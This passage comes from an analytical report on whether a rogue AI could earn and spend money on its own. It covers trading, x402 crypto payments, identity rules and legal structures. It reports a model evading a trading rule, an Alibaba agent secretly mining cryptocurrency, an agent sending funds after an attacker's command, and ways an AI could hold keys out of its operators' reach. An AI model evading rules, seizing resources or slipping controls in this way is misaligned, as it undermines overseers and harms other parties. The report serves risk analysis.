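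Testing on live prices avoids leakage, because the training text can't contain prices that don't exist yet. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) argues that this is the most faithful kind of test. But it is slow, because a year of live evidence takes a year to collect.

Most evidence from live trading so far suggests that AI models struggle to trade profitably. Jim Moran, who writes the investment blog Flat Circle, looked at 11 AI trading contests. ThinkAdvisor reports that each had at least one profitable model, but the middle-ranking model made money in only two.

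But public contests could miss the best traders. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues in *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* that the public results so far are indistinguishable from chance, but that people with a working strategy would keep it quiet. Secrecy would be rational, since rivals who copy a strategy reduce its profits, and a rogue AI would have the same reason to hide its success. The lack of public winners is therefore weaker evidence that no agent can trade profitably than that an ordinary agent shouldn't expect to.

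### Forecasting and prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. These contracts look well suited to language models, which can read the news and estimate probabilities. In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days from 12 January 2026. The models could search the web and put at most 15% of their money into any one market. From 9 February they also traded with real money on a rival exchange, Polymarket.

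| Model | Kalshi, 57 days | Polymarket, last four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 0% (no trades) |

On Polymarket the models could choose from the whole exchange, while on Kalshi they had a fixed list of 29 types of market. Zhang and colleagues can't say whether the smaller losses came from better choices or more favourable prices. More research did not clearly help. Grok 4.20, the winner of Alpha Arena's season 1.5, was up 15.5% on Kalshi on 6 February. A contest that ended that day would have seemed to confirm its skill, but a month later it was down 20%.

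Grok 4.20 also won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket and still lost money overall. It made only 18 trades there, so the figure may not last, but the combination isn't strange. What matters is the price of each contract:

*expected profit = probability of winning − price − trading costs*

A forecaster who pays 75 cents for each $1 contract and wins 71% of the time loses about four cents per contract on average. The spread on these contracts is often two to five cents, which can easily exceed the forecaster's advantage.

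Success in forecasting tournaments doesn't translate directly into trading profit. In 2026 an AI won a Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus. Tournaments reward accurate probabilities. But if an AI correctly gives an event an 80% chance, and a contract that pays $1 if the event happens already costs 80 cents, buying the contract has no expected profit. To make money, the AI has to find events where its forecast is more accurate than the market price, and then find someone willing to sell it enough contracts at that price.

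Still, such a win is a good sign for an AI's prospects as a trader. A trader can ignore every market except the few that are clearly mispriced, while a tournament forecaster gains little by skipping hard questions. Suppose an AI regularly finds contracts that cost 82 cents, including fees, on events that have an 85% chance of happening. It expects to make three cents on each, so it must buy 292,000 a year to earn $8,760. If each bet lasts a month, that takes about $20,000 of capital, far less than the $87,600 in the earlier example. But the AI must also find more than $239,000 of mispriced contracts every year, and other accurate forecasters will be looking for the same ones.

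Predicting company results has a similar limitation. ThinkAdvisor describes a late 2025 test by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha in which ChatGPT was right about the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time. It is hard to tell how impressive this is without knowing how often a simple rule such as "always guess up" would have been right. A share can also fall after good results if buyers had expected even better ones.

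### Manipulation and faulty contracts

An ordinary trader profits by judging prices better than other people do, by taking a risk that others will pay to avoid, or by exploiting price differences, such as buying bitcoin on one exchange and selling it for more on another. A manipulator makes other people misjudge the price, for example through the false claims and self-trading described earlier, or by placing large orders that it intends to cancel. An agent that bets on an event and then secretly causes it also cheats the people on the other side of the bet.

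Another way to get money on a blockchain is to exploit mistakes in smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to fixed rules. Someone who finds a mistake may be able to withdraw other people's deposits with instructions that the program accepts. This is much closer to theft than to trading, because the depositors never agreed to lose their money. It also requires little capital and no ability to predict prices, only skill at finding mistakes in code. An AI's success at it would therefore be almost no evidence that the AI could support itself by honest trading.

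An agent told only to make money might not respect these boundaries. While preparing Alpha Arena, Nof1 tried a rule that stopped a model from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash complained about the rule in its private reasoning, announced an unnecessary trading plan to reset the count, and went back to holding. This harmed nobody, but the same habit would cost other traders money if the rule it evaded were a ban on manipulation.

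## How software can receive, hold and spend money

An AI agent needs a way to receive and spend gifts, fees and trading profits. People mostly use bank accounts for this. Software can't open a bank account in its own name, but it can hold cryptocurrency, and since 2025 it has been able to pay for some online services without a human approving each purchase.

### Accounts and keys

A bank account is a record of what the bank owes a customer, and the bank can refuse a payment or freeze the account. The bank also has to know who the customer is. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that this requirement shuts agents out, since they have no passport or other government identity. A person can let an agent make payments from their account, but they remain the account holder and can withdraw the permission.

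A cryptocurrency wallet depends on a pair of very large numbers, called keys. The public key determines the address to which other people send money, and the private key creates the signatures that authorise payments from that address. The computers that run the blockchain check that the signature is valid and that the address holds enough money, but not who signed or whether the signer is a person. A program can create a pair of keys in a fraction of a second without anyone's permission.

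Anyone who knows the private key can therefore spend the money. A developer who keeps a copy of the key can empty the agent's wallet at any time. Whoever operates the server can usually do the same, because they can read what is stored on it. If the agent copies itself and its key to other machines, every copy can spend the whole balance.

Banks can often reverse a payment that went to the wrong person, but normally nobody can reverse a payment on a blockchain. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes two such losses. An agent called Lobstar Wilde meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent about $100,000 of cryptocurrency to an attacker who had managed to give it a command. Either mistake would have emptied the $50,000 fund used in the earlier estimates.

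### One payment through x402

Most cryptocurrencies are awkward for paying bills because their prices move, so agents mainly use stablecoins, which are designed to keep a fixed price, usually one US dollar. The most important stablecoin for agents is USDC, issued by the company Circle.

The most widely used system for agents' payments is x402, which the American crypto exchange Coinbase developed. Its name comes from code 402, "Payment Required", one of the standard replies a web server can give. The code had gone almost unused until x402 revived it. Suppose an agent wants a single piece of market data that costs one cent:

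1. The agent asks the web service for the data.
2. The service replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent's software signs an authorisation for one cent of USDC with its private key, and sends the request again with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that processes these payments, checks the authorisation and submits it to the blockchain. It also pays the network's transaction fee, known as gas.
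5. The cent moves from the agent's address to the seller's, and the service sends the data.

The agent doesn't need a password or an account with the seller. Nor does it need a second cryptocurrency for the gas.

Card companies can't easily compete for such small payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard American online card fee of 2.9% plus 30 cents, which is about 30 times the price of a one-cent purchase. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the total gas for 136.7 million x402 payments at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. That is still more than a tenth-of-a-cent payment is worth, so the smallest payments make sense only while facilitators keep covering the gas.

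An agent can also sell services. For example, it could run a web service that checks code and charge other programs two cents per check. It would be paid immediately, whereas card payments commonly take one to three business days to settle. It could also spend the money through x402, where the services on sale include answers from AI models. In principle, an agent could use one wallet to collect its income and pay for much of its computation, without converting anything into ordinary money.

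### Wallets that companies sell for agents

Most products that let AI agents pay use a wallet that belongs to a person or company. Several card and banking products, for example, let an agent buy things for a consumer from the consumer's own account. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) lists two standards that also assume the agent is acting for a user. Google's AP2 checks that the user has authorised the agent's purchase, and a standard from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe lets users complete a purchase while talking to an AI assistant.

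Crypto products vary more. Some companies top up all their customers' agents' wallets from a central fund and hold the keys, so they can stop a payment by refusing to sign it. Developers can use Coinbase's AgentKit tools to give an agent a wallet and let it trade or create smart contracts. Coinbase has since released wallet products specifically for agents, in February and June 2026. The February product, Agentic Wallets, lets the person who sets up a wallet limit how much the agent can spend per session or per transaction.

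Limits like these would have greatly reduced the loss from Lobstar Wilde's mistake. Products that offer them are designed to let a customer delegate spending without handing over control. If a rogue AI used one, the customer could lower its limit to zero. The AI would be more independent if it created its own keys, and free software for this has existed since Bitcoin began.

### How much of the traffic comes from agents

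Headlines about x402 usually give the number of payments. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, counted more than 138 million on Coinbase's Base network since x402 launched in May 2025, according to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*. A Turkish news report, *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı*, notes that this figure doesn't measure users or dollars, and that over 87% of the payments were for ten cents or less.

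Hodge, of TRM Labs, another blockchain analysis company, counted 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million up to September 2026, an average of about 26 cents. His total is higher than Chainalysis's partly because he included two more networks, Solana and Polygon. Ling and colleagues covered Base in most detail, but only from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. Jin and colleagues studied a single month on Base. *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), by the data company Bitquery, uses the widest definition, counting every payment "of that shape", whether or not it involved agents.

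| Source | Networks and period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Chainalysis, reported by BTC-ECHO | Base, from May 2025 | Over 138 million | No total reported |
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Jin and colleagues | Base, 30 days to early August 2026 | 11.6 million | $639,000 |
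| Bitquery | Five networks, August 2026 | 18.3 million | $2.6 billion |

These figures are hard to reconcile, even for the same network. Adding the payments from the month that Jin and colleagues studied to Ling and colleagues' total gives about 148 million payments on Base by early August, already more than Chainalysis's figure. Chainalysis must have used a stricter definition or stopped counting earlier. Bitquery compares the agents' share of the billions it reports to the price of a used car. Almost all of those billions went through one bridge, a service that moves cryptocurrency between blockchains.

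The count is also easy to inflate. Since the facilitator pays the gas, a company can pay itself millions of times at almost no cost to make its service look busy. To detect this, Ling and colleagues traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went. They classed 21% of payments as fictitious because the payer and recipient were the same wallet or belonged to a closed group that only passed money among its members. Another 64% passed between wallets that appeared to be linked, for instance because the same source had funded them. Some of those may be a legitimate company's internal bookkeeping, but they are not sales to outside customers.

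That leaves 15% of payments that might be independent. The uncertainty is much greater in dollars, where independent trade could be anywhere from $187,861 to $20.3 million. The lower figure is the amount that demonstrably reached a service the researchers could identify in Coinbase's public catalogue. Subtracting the 54% of the $44.1 million that was fictitious gives the upper figure, which still includes payments between linked wallets.

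Hodge tried to separate agents from other buyers. He first removed payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten different buyers. About half the money, $25.6 million, remained. But an ordinary script that fetches the weather every hour leaves the same record as an agent, so he applied two tests to the remaining payments. The looser test accepted payers whose payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required payers to continue this pattern for months, and either to appear in a public register of agents or to pay more than one seller.

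By these tests, agents made between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining payments by value, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge acknowledges that this estimate could be too low, because an agent that repeatedly buys one service at a fixed price would look like a script. Even so, most of the money that passed through x402 probably did not come from AI agents making their own purchases.

Chainalysis is more optimistic about demand. Of the wallets that first received money in the third quarter of 2025 and made payments on at least two different days, 70.6% received more money within 30 days. For those first funded in the second quarter of 2026, the share was 89.3%. Chainalysis takes this as a sign that people have moved beyond one-off trials. That may be right, but a company paying itself also has to refill its wallets, so refills don't show that the customers are real.

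### What a seller earns

Most sellers in Coinbase's catalogue of services on Base have earned little or nothing. The catalogue advertised 25,163 services in June 2026, but they used only 811 different payment addresses. Ling and colleagues found that 624 of these addresses had received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10 in total. Those 624 had a median income of $3.96 over the whole period, which would pay for a little over an hour of constant work on the inexpensive model priced earlier.

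The averages for the month that Jin and colleagues measured are hardly better. They found 84,314 sellers and 16,892 buyers, and sellers received an average of about $7.58 each. Many of those sellers may not have been real businesses, which would leave more for the rest. But a new agent would still enter a market with about five sellers for every buyer.

Hodge estimates that agents spend only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. If all of that went to self-funding agents, it would keep two to five of them running constantly on the inexpensive model. An agent therefore can't yet count on other agents as customers, but its income isn't limited to what they spend, because it could also sell to people and ordinary programs.

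Demand may grow, because x402 is little more than a year old. Transactions above $1 now make up 95% of the value sent through x402 on Base, according to Chainalysis figures reported by the Bitcoin news site TFTC. A few regular customers paying several dollars per job would matter far more to an agent than thousands of one-cent sales. But the larger payments could just as easily include memecoin purchases, which Hodge says dominated x402 in late 2025.

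### Conway, an AI meant to pay for itself

Xu describes a loop in which agents sell services for cryptocurrency and spend it on the computing power they need to continue. In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced Conway, a project meant to put this into practice. He presented it as a way to build an AI that pays for its own existence. The software gives an agent a wallet for stablecoins, which the agent spends on server time and answers from AI models, and the agent stops running if it can't pay.

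The technology for an agent to spend money exists, but it is harder to establish that an agent earns what it spends. An agent can pay its bills for months from money that its creator put in the wallet at the start, just as Truth Terminal could have used Andreessen's grant. To show that an agent had supported itself, Wen would need to identify its wallet, separate customers' payments from deposits by people connected with the project, and compare the customers' payments with the agent's bills. The x402 studies can't show this for a single agent because they measure whole networks. Without such accounts, Conway is evidence that someone can build an agent that pays its own bills, but not that the agent can earn enough to cover them.

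Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder, objected to the aim itself, arguing that it is harmful to increase the distance between an AI's actions and human feedback. He thought this would mostly produce junk nobody needed with current models, and would raise the risk of a disaster people could not undo with much more powerful ones.

He also disputed that the agents were independent, since they relied on models run by OpenAI and Anthropic. This second objection is more immediate for self-funding, because either company could cut off even an agent with plenty of money.

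### Does cryptocurrency make a rogue AI harder to stop?

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents cryptocurrency creates new kinds of danger that ordinary money would not. Banks can halt a suspicious payment, but a blockchain has no central authority to do so. Addresses don't carry names, so investigators may struggle to tell which agent made a payment, or whether an agent made it at all. Smart contracts can also pay a supplier automatically once the supplier meets a condition, so the supplier doesn't have to trust the buyer or know that the buyer is an AI.

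One paper argues that it may be nearly impossible to stop an agent from raising money honestly, through ordinary cryptocurrency trading, and spending it on computing power for an attack. The agent's trades would look like everyone else's. The paper therefore recommends that developers treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself and test for it before releasing a model. It also mentions an agent that researchers at Alibaba were developing, which opened hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency without anyone telling it to. Because that agent misused the company's computers, the case is weak evidence about honest earning, but it suggests that an agent may go after cryptocurrency unprompted.

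The trading example depends on the agent making a profit, which the live contests described earlier give little reason to expect. Cryptocurrency removes some obstacles to receiving money, but an agent still needs someone to pay it.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a large survey, is more cautious, although Juels is one of its two editors. It lists unstoppable autonomous agents among the possible dangers of combining AI and crypto, but says researchers still need to work out which threats are realistic. It also concludes that meaningful integration of the two is at a very early stage. Crypto payments could suit agents because fees are low and no human has to own the account, but the survey says supporters should demonstrate a measurable advantage over ordinary payment systems.

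Part of the disagreement comes from treating payments and computation as the same problem. A smart contract runs on the blockchain, so it can keep collecting money after the agent that created it has shut down. The agent still needs a server, which the operator can switch off even if the agent pays its bill automatically.

A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip, can hide a program and its data from the machine's operator. An agent inside one could keep its private key secret, so the operator could no longer copy the key and take the money. Allen and colleagues distinguish this confidentiality from availability, which means that a system keeps running when people need it. Blockchains provide availability by spreading the work over many computers, but a single protected chip stops when someone cuts the power. To keep running, the agent would need copies on other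 operators' machines, with the extra costs described at the start.

### Who can still refuse or freeze a payment

Cryptocurrency has also brought back some of the intermediaries it was meant to remove:

| Intermediary | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Stablecoin issuer | Block an address or freeze the coins in it |
| Company that holds an agent's keys | Refuse to sign a payment |
| Facilitator | Refuse to submit an x402 payment |
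| Exchange | Demand proof of identity, or refuse to change cryptocurrency into ordinary money |
| Seller, including an AI company | Refuse the agent's business |
| Server operator | Shut the agent down |

USDC makes up 99.6% of the value that Hodge traced through x402, so its issuer, Circle, could freeze almost any wallet that an agent uses for these payments. TFTC, writing from a Bitcoin supporter's point of view, similarly complains that x402 payments on Base depend on both Circle and Coinbase. An agent that kept its savings in bitcoin would have no issuer that could freeze them, but it would have to accept bitcoin's changing price and find sellers willing to take it.

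Marino and Juels accept that these controls reduce the dangers but warn that enforcement is uneven. They propose several safeguards that build on these controls, including spending limits for agents, wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's, and human approval for payments that look unusual. A developer can impose the first two before an agent goes rogue, but neither restricts a second wallet that the agent creates for itself. In that case, the issuer and the sellers would have to act.

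To do that, they have to know which address belongs to the agent. Hodge explains that this is difficult because registering an agent is voluntary and most owners don't do it. The payments are also too small to reach the amounts at which companies normally start to look closely, and there are so many of them that they overwhelm checks designed for human customers. An agent that quietly bought a few dollars of computing a day might attract no attention. Once someone identified its address, however, the public record would show every payment made from it, including those to whoever was hosting the agent.

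## Whether an AI with no legal identity can earn honestly

Most freelance websites, banks and large exchanges check who their users are, though a cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require a name. An AI has no passport, and the law does not treat it as a person. If it could pass identity checks only by lying, much of the income described so far would not be honest.

"Legitimate" income can mean income that deceives nobody, that a platform permits or that breaks no law, and income can meet one of these standards but fail another. A freelancer who uses an unapproved program to search for jobs breaks Upwork's rules without deceiving any client. A contractor who wins a contract illegally can go to prison even if his work is excellent.

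Suppose four agents each build a website for a client who pays $200. The websites are equally good, and the agents differ only in what they tell the client.

| Agent | What the client learns | Upwork's rules | US fraud law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | A named person uses an AI and answers for its work | Allowed, within limits | No fraud if the claims are true |
| Candid | The seller is an AI that nobody owns | Cannot hold an account | No fraud |
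| Silent | Nothing, so the client assumes the seller is a person | Cannot hold an account | Unsettled |
| Impostor | The seller is a particular person, whose name is invented, stolen or lent | Grounds for a permanent ban | Probably fraud if the identity mattered to the client |

### What Upwork checks

Upwork can ask freelancers for a government photo ID and a short video call or photo to confirm it is theirs. The name must also match the one on their payment and tax details. Freelancers who don't complete the check can't bid for jobs or withdraw their earnings, and in serious cases Upwork may return the money to clients. A clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Identity and Location Verification* lets Upwork repeat its checks periodically and confirm who owns an email or financial account. An AI posing as a person could therefore lose its account, reputation and any earnings it had not withdrawn,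 even after months of good work.

An agent that says it is an AI can't open an account on Upwork, however good the websites it builds are, because it has no identity to verify. An agent that simply doesn't mention being an AI can't register without posing as a person, because registering requires it to say who it is. It can stay silent only where nobody asks, such as on its own website.

Eurofound's *Upwork rolls out AI agent and updates its global TOS* describes Upwork terms, in force since September 2025, that allow freelancers to use generative AI but forbid them to misrepresent work they made with it. Upwork's *Trust and Safety AI Update* (2023) had already classed heavy reliance on AI for a proposal or a piece of work as misrepresentation when the client had restricted its use. A verified freelancer can therefore deliver an AI-built website to a client who doesn't object.

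Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly* requires permission for any program that sends requests automatically or acts faster than a person could. Someone who uses one without permission risks a warning, a temporary restriction or a permanent block. Even an approved program may not send proposals in bulk, as an agent with a low success rate might do to find enough work.

In July 2026 Upwork added terms for an invitation-only trial in which users connect AI agents to their accounts. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), a machine-written summary of those terms, an agent can search for jobs and draft proposals or messages for the user to approve. It can't enter into a contract or move money; the user has to log in and do that personally. Everything the agent sends to other users must be labeled as involving AI. The user is as responsible for the agent's actions as for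 their own, and pays for them even after rejecting a draft.

These rules suit an agent that has an owner. They also require a human to take the job and collect the money, the two steps that matter most for self-funding. Upwork also allows each user only one account, so an owner couldn't simply open another for every copy of the agent.

Other marketplaces treat AI differently. Fiverr tells clients that freelancers may not disclose all their tools, so clients who don't want AI used should say so early. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, describes the product as human judgement and treats automated answers as a problem. A client who pays to learn how people react to a photograph doesn't get that from software, even if its answer is sensible.

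### Good work is no defence

Breaking a website's rules is not normally a crime in itself. Lying to win a job is more serious. The US Supreme Court decided in *Kousisis et al. v. United States* (2025) that it can be fraud even if the buyer gets what they wanted.

Stamatios Kousisis managed projects for Alpha Painting and Construction, which won work on a bridge and a railway station in Philadelphia. Pennsylvania's transport department required bidders to give part of the work to a disadvantaged business, a type of small firm the government wanted to support. Kousisis promised to buy about $6.4 million of painting supplies from one such firm, Markias. For about $170,000, Markias only passed invoices and cheques between Alpha and the real suppliers, and supplied no paint itself. Alpha's painting satisfied the department, and the company made a gross profit of more than $20 million.

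A jury convicted Kousisis and Alpha of wire fraud, the federal crime of using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by deception. The defendants argued on appeal that the department had lost nothing because it had received the paintwork it paid for. Several federal appeals courts had accepted similar arguments in other cases, and several had rejected them.

On 22 May 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions. The wire fraud statute requires a scheme to obtain money or property through false claims, and does not mention loss. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote for the majority that people "obtain" money even if they give something of equal value in return. Kousisis and Alpha had argued that the word "fraud" traditionally implied a loss, but the Court found that older law did not always require one. Someone suing for damages over a deception had to show a financial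 loss, while someone asking a court to cancel a contract usually did not. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that victims may receive full value for their money and still suffer an injury, because they spent it in reliance on lies.

So the quality of the impostor's website would not protect anyone who had knowingly used a false name to sell it, even if the $200 price was a bargain and the client was delighted.

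The decision makes a lie in business a crime only when the seller is after the client's money or property and the lie is material, meaning roughly that it mattered to the deal. An agent working for a fee plainly meets the first condition. The US Supreme Court did not settle exactly what makes a lie material, because Kousisis and Alpha had not disputed that theirs was.

That open question could decide the case of an AI posing as a person. Under one common test, a lie is material if a reasonable buyer would give it weight when deciding whether to buy. Many clients would care that their web designer was a program, if only because they would have no one to sue. Under a stricter test, the lie must concern the essence of the bargain. Someone buying a website arguably bargained for the website, regardless of who or what made it. But if the client had asked for work by a human, the lie would probably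 be material under both tests.

Two justices had reservations about the majority's reasoning. According to the legal journalist Amy Howe, Neil Gorsuch warned that it could turn prosecutors and courts into "morality police" who punish harmless lies. Sonia Sotomayor would have limited the ruling to cases where the seller promises one thing and delivers something materially different. Under her approach, a seller who gave a false name but delivered exactly the website the client ordered might not have committed fraud.

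An agent that stays silent about being an AI is harder to classify because it has told no lie. American courts don't generally treat silence as fraud unless the seller had a duty to speak, but they can treat a misleading half-truth as fraud. A web page that lists prices and examples of past work is probably safe, but one that shows a photograph of a designer with "ten years' experience" makes a false claim. Once a client asks whether the agent is human, it must tell the truth, refuse to answer or lie.

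### Real work under false names

North Korean computer workers are the closest human comparison to the impostor. They take remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names, do real programming, and send much of their pay to the North Korean government. They usually need facilitators, people in the employer's country who help make the false identity convincing.

In July 2025 a federal court sentenced one facilitator, Christina Chapman of Arizona, to 102 months in prison. She kept employers' laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. The US Department of Justice said her scheme used 68 stolen identities, deceived 309 American businesses and brought in more than $17 million. That averages about $55,000 per business, enough to run an agent constantly for roughly two to six years on the inexpensive model priced earlier.

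A case from November 2025 is even closer to that of an AI with a willing human helper. Three American men pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud after letting North Korean workers get jobs under the men's names. According to the Department of Justice, employers paid about $1.28 million in salaries, most of which went overseas. One of the men, then a US Army soldier, received at least $51,397, while the others received at least $3,450 and $4,500. The men had agreed to the use of their identities, but their consent didn't excuse deceiving the employers.

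The same month, Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, pleaded guilty to supplying identities to overseas workers, including North Koreans, who used them to get jobs at 40 American companies. His website had offered accounts on freelance platforms for sale or rent until the American authorities seized it in 2024. Evidently some people who could do the work were willing to pay for a name to do it under. A capable AI might be too, and its money would attract similar suppliers.

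Employers can lose a lot of money even when they get real work. In June 2025 the Department of Justice described a scheme that reached more than 100 American companies and earned more than $5 million. Legal fees, network repairs and other losses cost the companies at least $3 million. A company that discovers an unknown AI in its systems would probably also pay for an investigation, even if the AI had taken nothing.

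The comparison has important limits. American sanctions restrict payments that benefit North Korea, so an employer could not lawfully hire these workers even if it knew who they were. No such sanctions apply to an AI merely because nobody owns it. Prosecutors have also accused some of the workers of theft, including more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency in one case, so false identities were far from the only danger. The workers were skilled people with salaried jobs, whereas the best AI agents in the freelance tests failed most projects. The figures cover only schemes that investigators found, so they don't show how often such a worker gets caught.

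The North Korean workers can also be defendants, even if American courts can rarely reach them. An AI can't.

### Who answers for the software

Courts do not recognise AI software as a legal actor, and Qu and colleagues note that courts normally look to the people who developed, deployed or operated it. They cite a 2025 Florida case in which a judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers to proceed after a teenager's suicide. This approach works less well for a rogue AI whose developer has vanished or lost control. Once the AI has changed its own methods and started copies of itself, its behaviour may be hard to trace to any particular person's choices.

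A prosecutor would therefore look at what people did. Under US federal law, someone who deliberately causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves is guilty of that crime. A person who set up an agent to win jobs under false names could not escape liability by pointing out that the program sent the messages.

A helper's liability is less clear if the agent devises the scheme and then recruits him. Aiding a crime normally requires somebody else to have committed one, and a conspiracy requires at least two people to agree. If software can't commit a crime or make an agreement in the legal sense, those charges are hard to apply. Prosecutors may not need them, though, because a helper who lends an agent his name, sits through the identity check and lets clients believe he does the work is deceiving the clients himself.

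An innocent helper doesn't commit fraud, because fraud requires an intention to deceive. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. Someone who takes a photograph or collects a parcel for an agent through such a site hasn't deceived anyone just by doing so. The agent may even have told them that it was an AI.

The candid agent avoids fraud but has trouble making an enforceable contract, since a contract needs at least two legal parties. A model law that most US states have adopted lets automated systems form contracts, but on behalf of the people or companies that use them. An agent that acts for nobody has no such party. It couldn't sue a client who refused to pay, and a client whose website collapsed would have nobody to sue. The agent would need payment in advance, a client who trusts it, or a smart contract that releases the money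 on delivery.

### Companies with no members

A company could sign those contracts. Companies are legal persons, which can own money, make agreements, sue and be sued. They normally have human owners or managers somewhere behind them, but Shawn Bayern (2014), a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that American law may not require this. His argument concerns the limited liability company, or LLC, a common form of small business whose owners the law calls members:

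1. A person creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The company's operating agreement, which contains its internal rules, requires it to act as a particular piece of software decides.
3. The person gives the company its starting money and puts the software in charge.
4. The person resigns, leaving a company with no members that still follows the software's decisions.

The main difficulty is that, under a model law many states have followed, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this rule, because it is not on the model law's list of provisions that founders cannot change. He also considers an arrangement in which two companies own each other, so that each has a member. In both versions, the software would control a legal person without being one itself.

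Matthew Scherer (2018) rejects this reading of the law in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, and there is a good case for his view. The 90 days make most sense as time to replace the last member after they die or leave, and a judge might well refuse to treat that grace period as permission to exist forever without a member.

Lynn LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern's idea can work and considers it dangerous. He argues that software-controlled companies would do best at crime, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. They could move to another state or country if one banned them, and they could hide that no human controlled them, because governments often don't know who controls a company. In March 2025 the US Treasury loosened its rules by exempting companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it.

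Even if Bayern is right, his company still needs people. Someone has to create it, and American states require a company to keep a registered agent, a person or firm with a local address that can receive legal papers. US banks also generally have to identify an individual who controls a company before opening an account for it. If nobody controls it, the company may get no account, although it could still use a wallet. Falsely naming someone would involve the deception that the company was supposed to avoid.

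### Trusts and limited personality

A donor could also try to set up a trust to keep an AI running, with a human or a company as trustee to receive money and pay for servers. A trustee holds property and must use it for someone's benefit or, in some cases, for a stated purpose. Under existing law an AI can't be the trustee or the beneficiary, but many US states allow purpose trusts with no human beneficiary. The model law on trusts usually limits these to 21 years, and some states allow longer.

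This arrangement would involve no lie and could continue after any one supporter lost interest. But the trustee would decide whether to pay each bill, and might be legally required to stop payments if the AI broke the law. As with Truth Terminal, people would control the money for the AI. Lazar reports that Andy Ayrey wanted to go further and give the bot legal authority over its wallet, though Lazar doubted that the tax authorities would accept this.

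Changing the law is the most direct option. Lazar asks whether an agent that had supported itself for years, with gains and losses of its own, should count as a separate legal entity that others could sue for defamation. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited form of legal personality, granted for practical reasons and without the rights of a human being. A court could fine such an agent, order it to stop an activity or make it pay compensation. The law could also require it to carry insurance or post a bond, which is money set aside to cover possible harm.

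The main objection is that developers could release an agent, collect money from it and then blame it for any damage, knowing that it owned too little to pay. Qu and colleagues therefore prefer to let authorities freeze or seize the agent's funds and to keep people liable if they helped deploy it or benefited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards.

That proposal helps victims only if the agent has money that a court can reach. A rogue AI might keep its savings in cryptocurrencies that no issuer can freeze. It would also have little reason to register if registration only exposed it to fines. Access to banks, clients and enforceable contracts would give it a reason to register, though an agent that already earned enough through a wallet could do without them.

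### Which honest routes need a person

A candid agent can accept gifts, sell services from its own website for cryptocurrency, and trade on blockchain exchanges that don't require a name, all without lying or having a human sign anything. But the legal status of its contracts is uncertain, and most sellers of the services it can sell this way have so far earned very little from them.

Freelance platforms, bank accounts and ordinary exchanges offer more customers or easier access to dollars, but an honest agent can use them only through a human. Ayrey, the custodian of Truth Terminal's wallet, is one such human, and the user in Upwork's trial is another. The human need not contribute any money, so the agent could still fund itself.

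A truly rogue AI would have trouble using a human proxy honestly. If the person can approve contracts, withhold payments and stop the AI, they control at least that part of its business, so the AI isn't fully rogue. If the person only follows the AI's instructions, they would be lying if they told a bank or platform that they were in charge. They could instead say that they accept responsibility for an AI they don't control. People do accept liability for things they can't fully control, such as animals, but a bank or platform would have to agree to the arrangement and would have good reason to refuse.

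## What evidence of AI fraud adds if honest income is possible

To support itself, an agent needs only one source of income that covers its costs. If it can pay its bills by checking code for customers, it will survive even if it can't run a scam. So evidence that AI systems are bad at fraud can't show that they are unable to fund themselves.

Proof that an AI could fund itself through fraud would show that self-funding is possible even if honest income were not. The evidence so far falls well short of that, mainly because people still supply the accounts and collect the money. It can make self-funding through fraud seem more likely, but this matters less the more likely honest income already is.

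### A model with two routes

Let *h* be the chance that honest income would be enough and *f* the chance that fraud would be. If the two are independent, the agent goes without funding only when both fail, so

*chance of self-funding = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − f)*

Suppose a new study of AI scams leads someone to raise their estimate of *f* from 0.3 to 0.6. The table shows how this changes the total.

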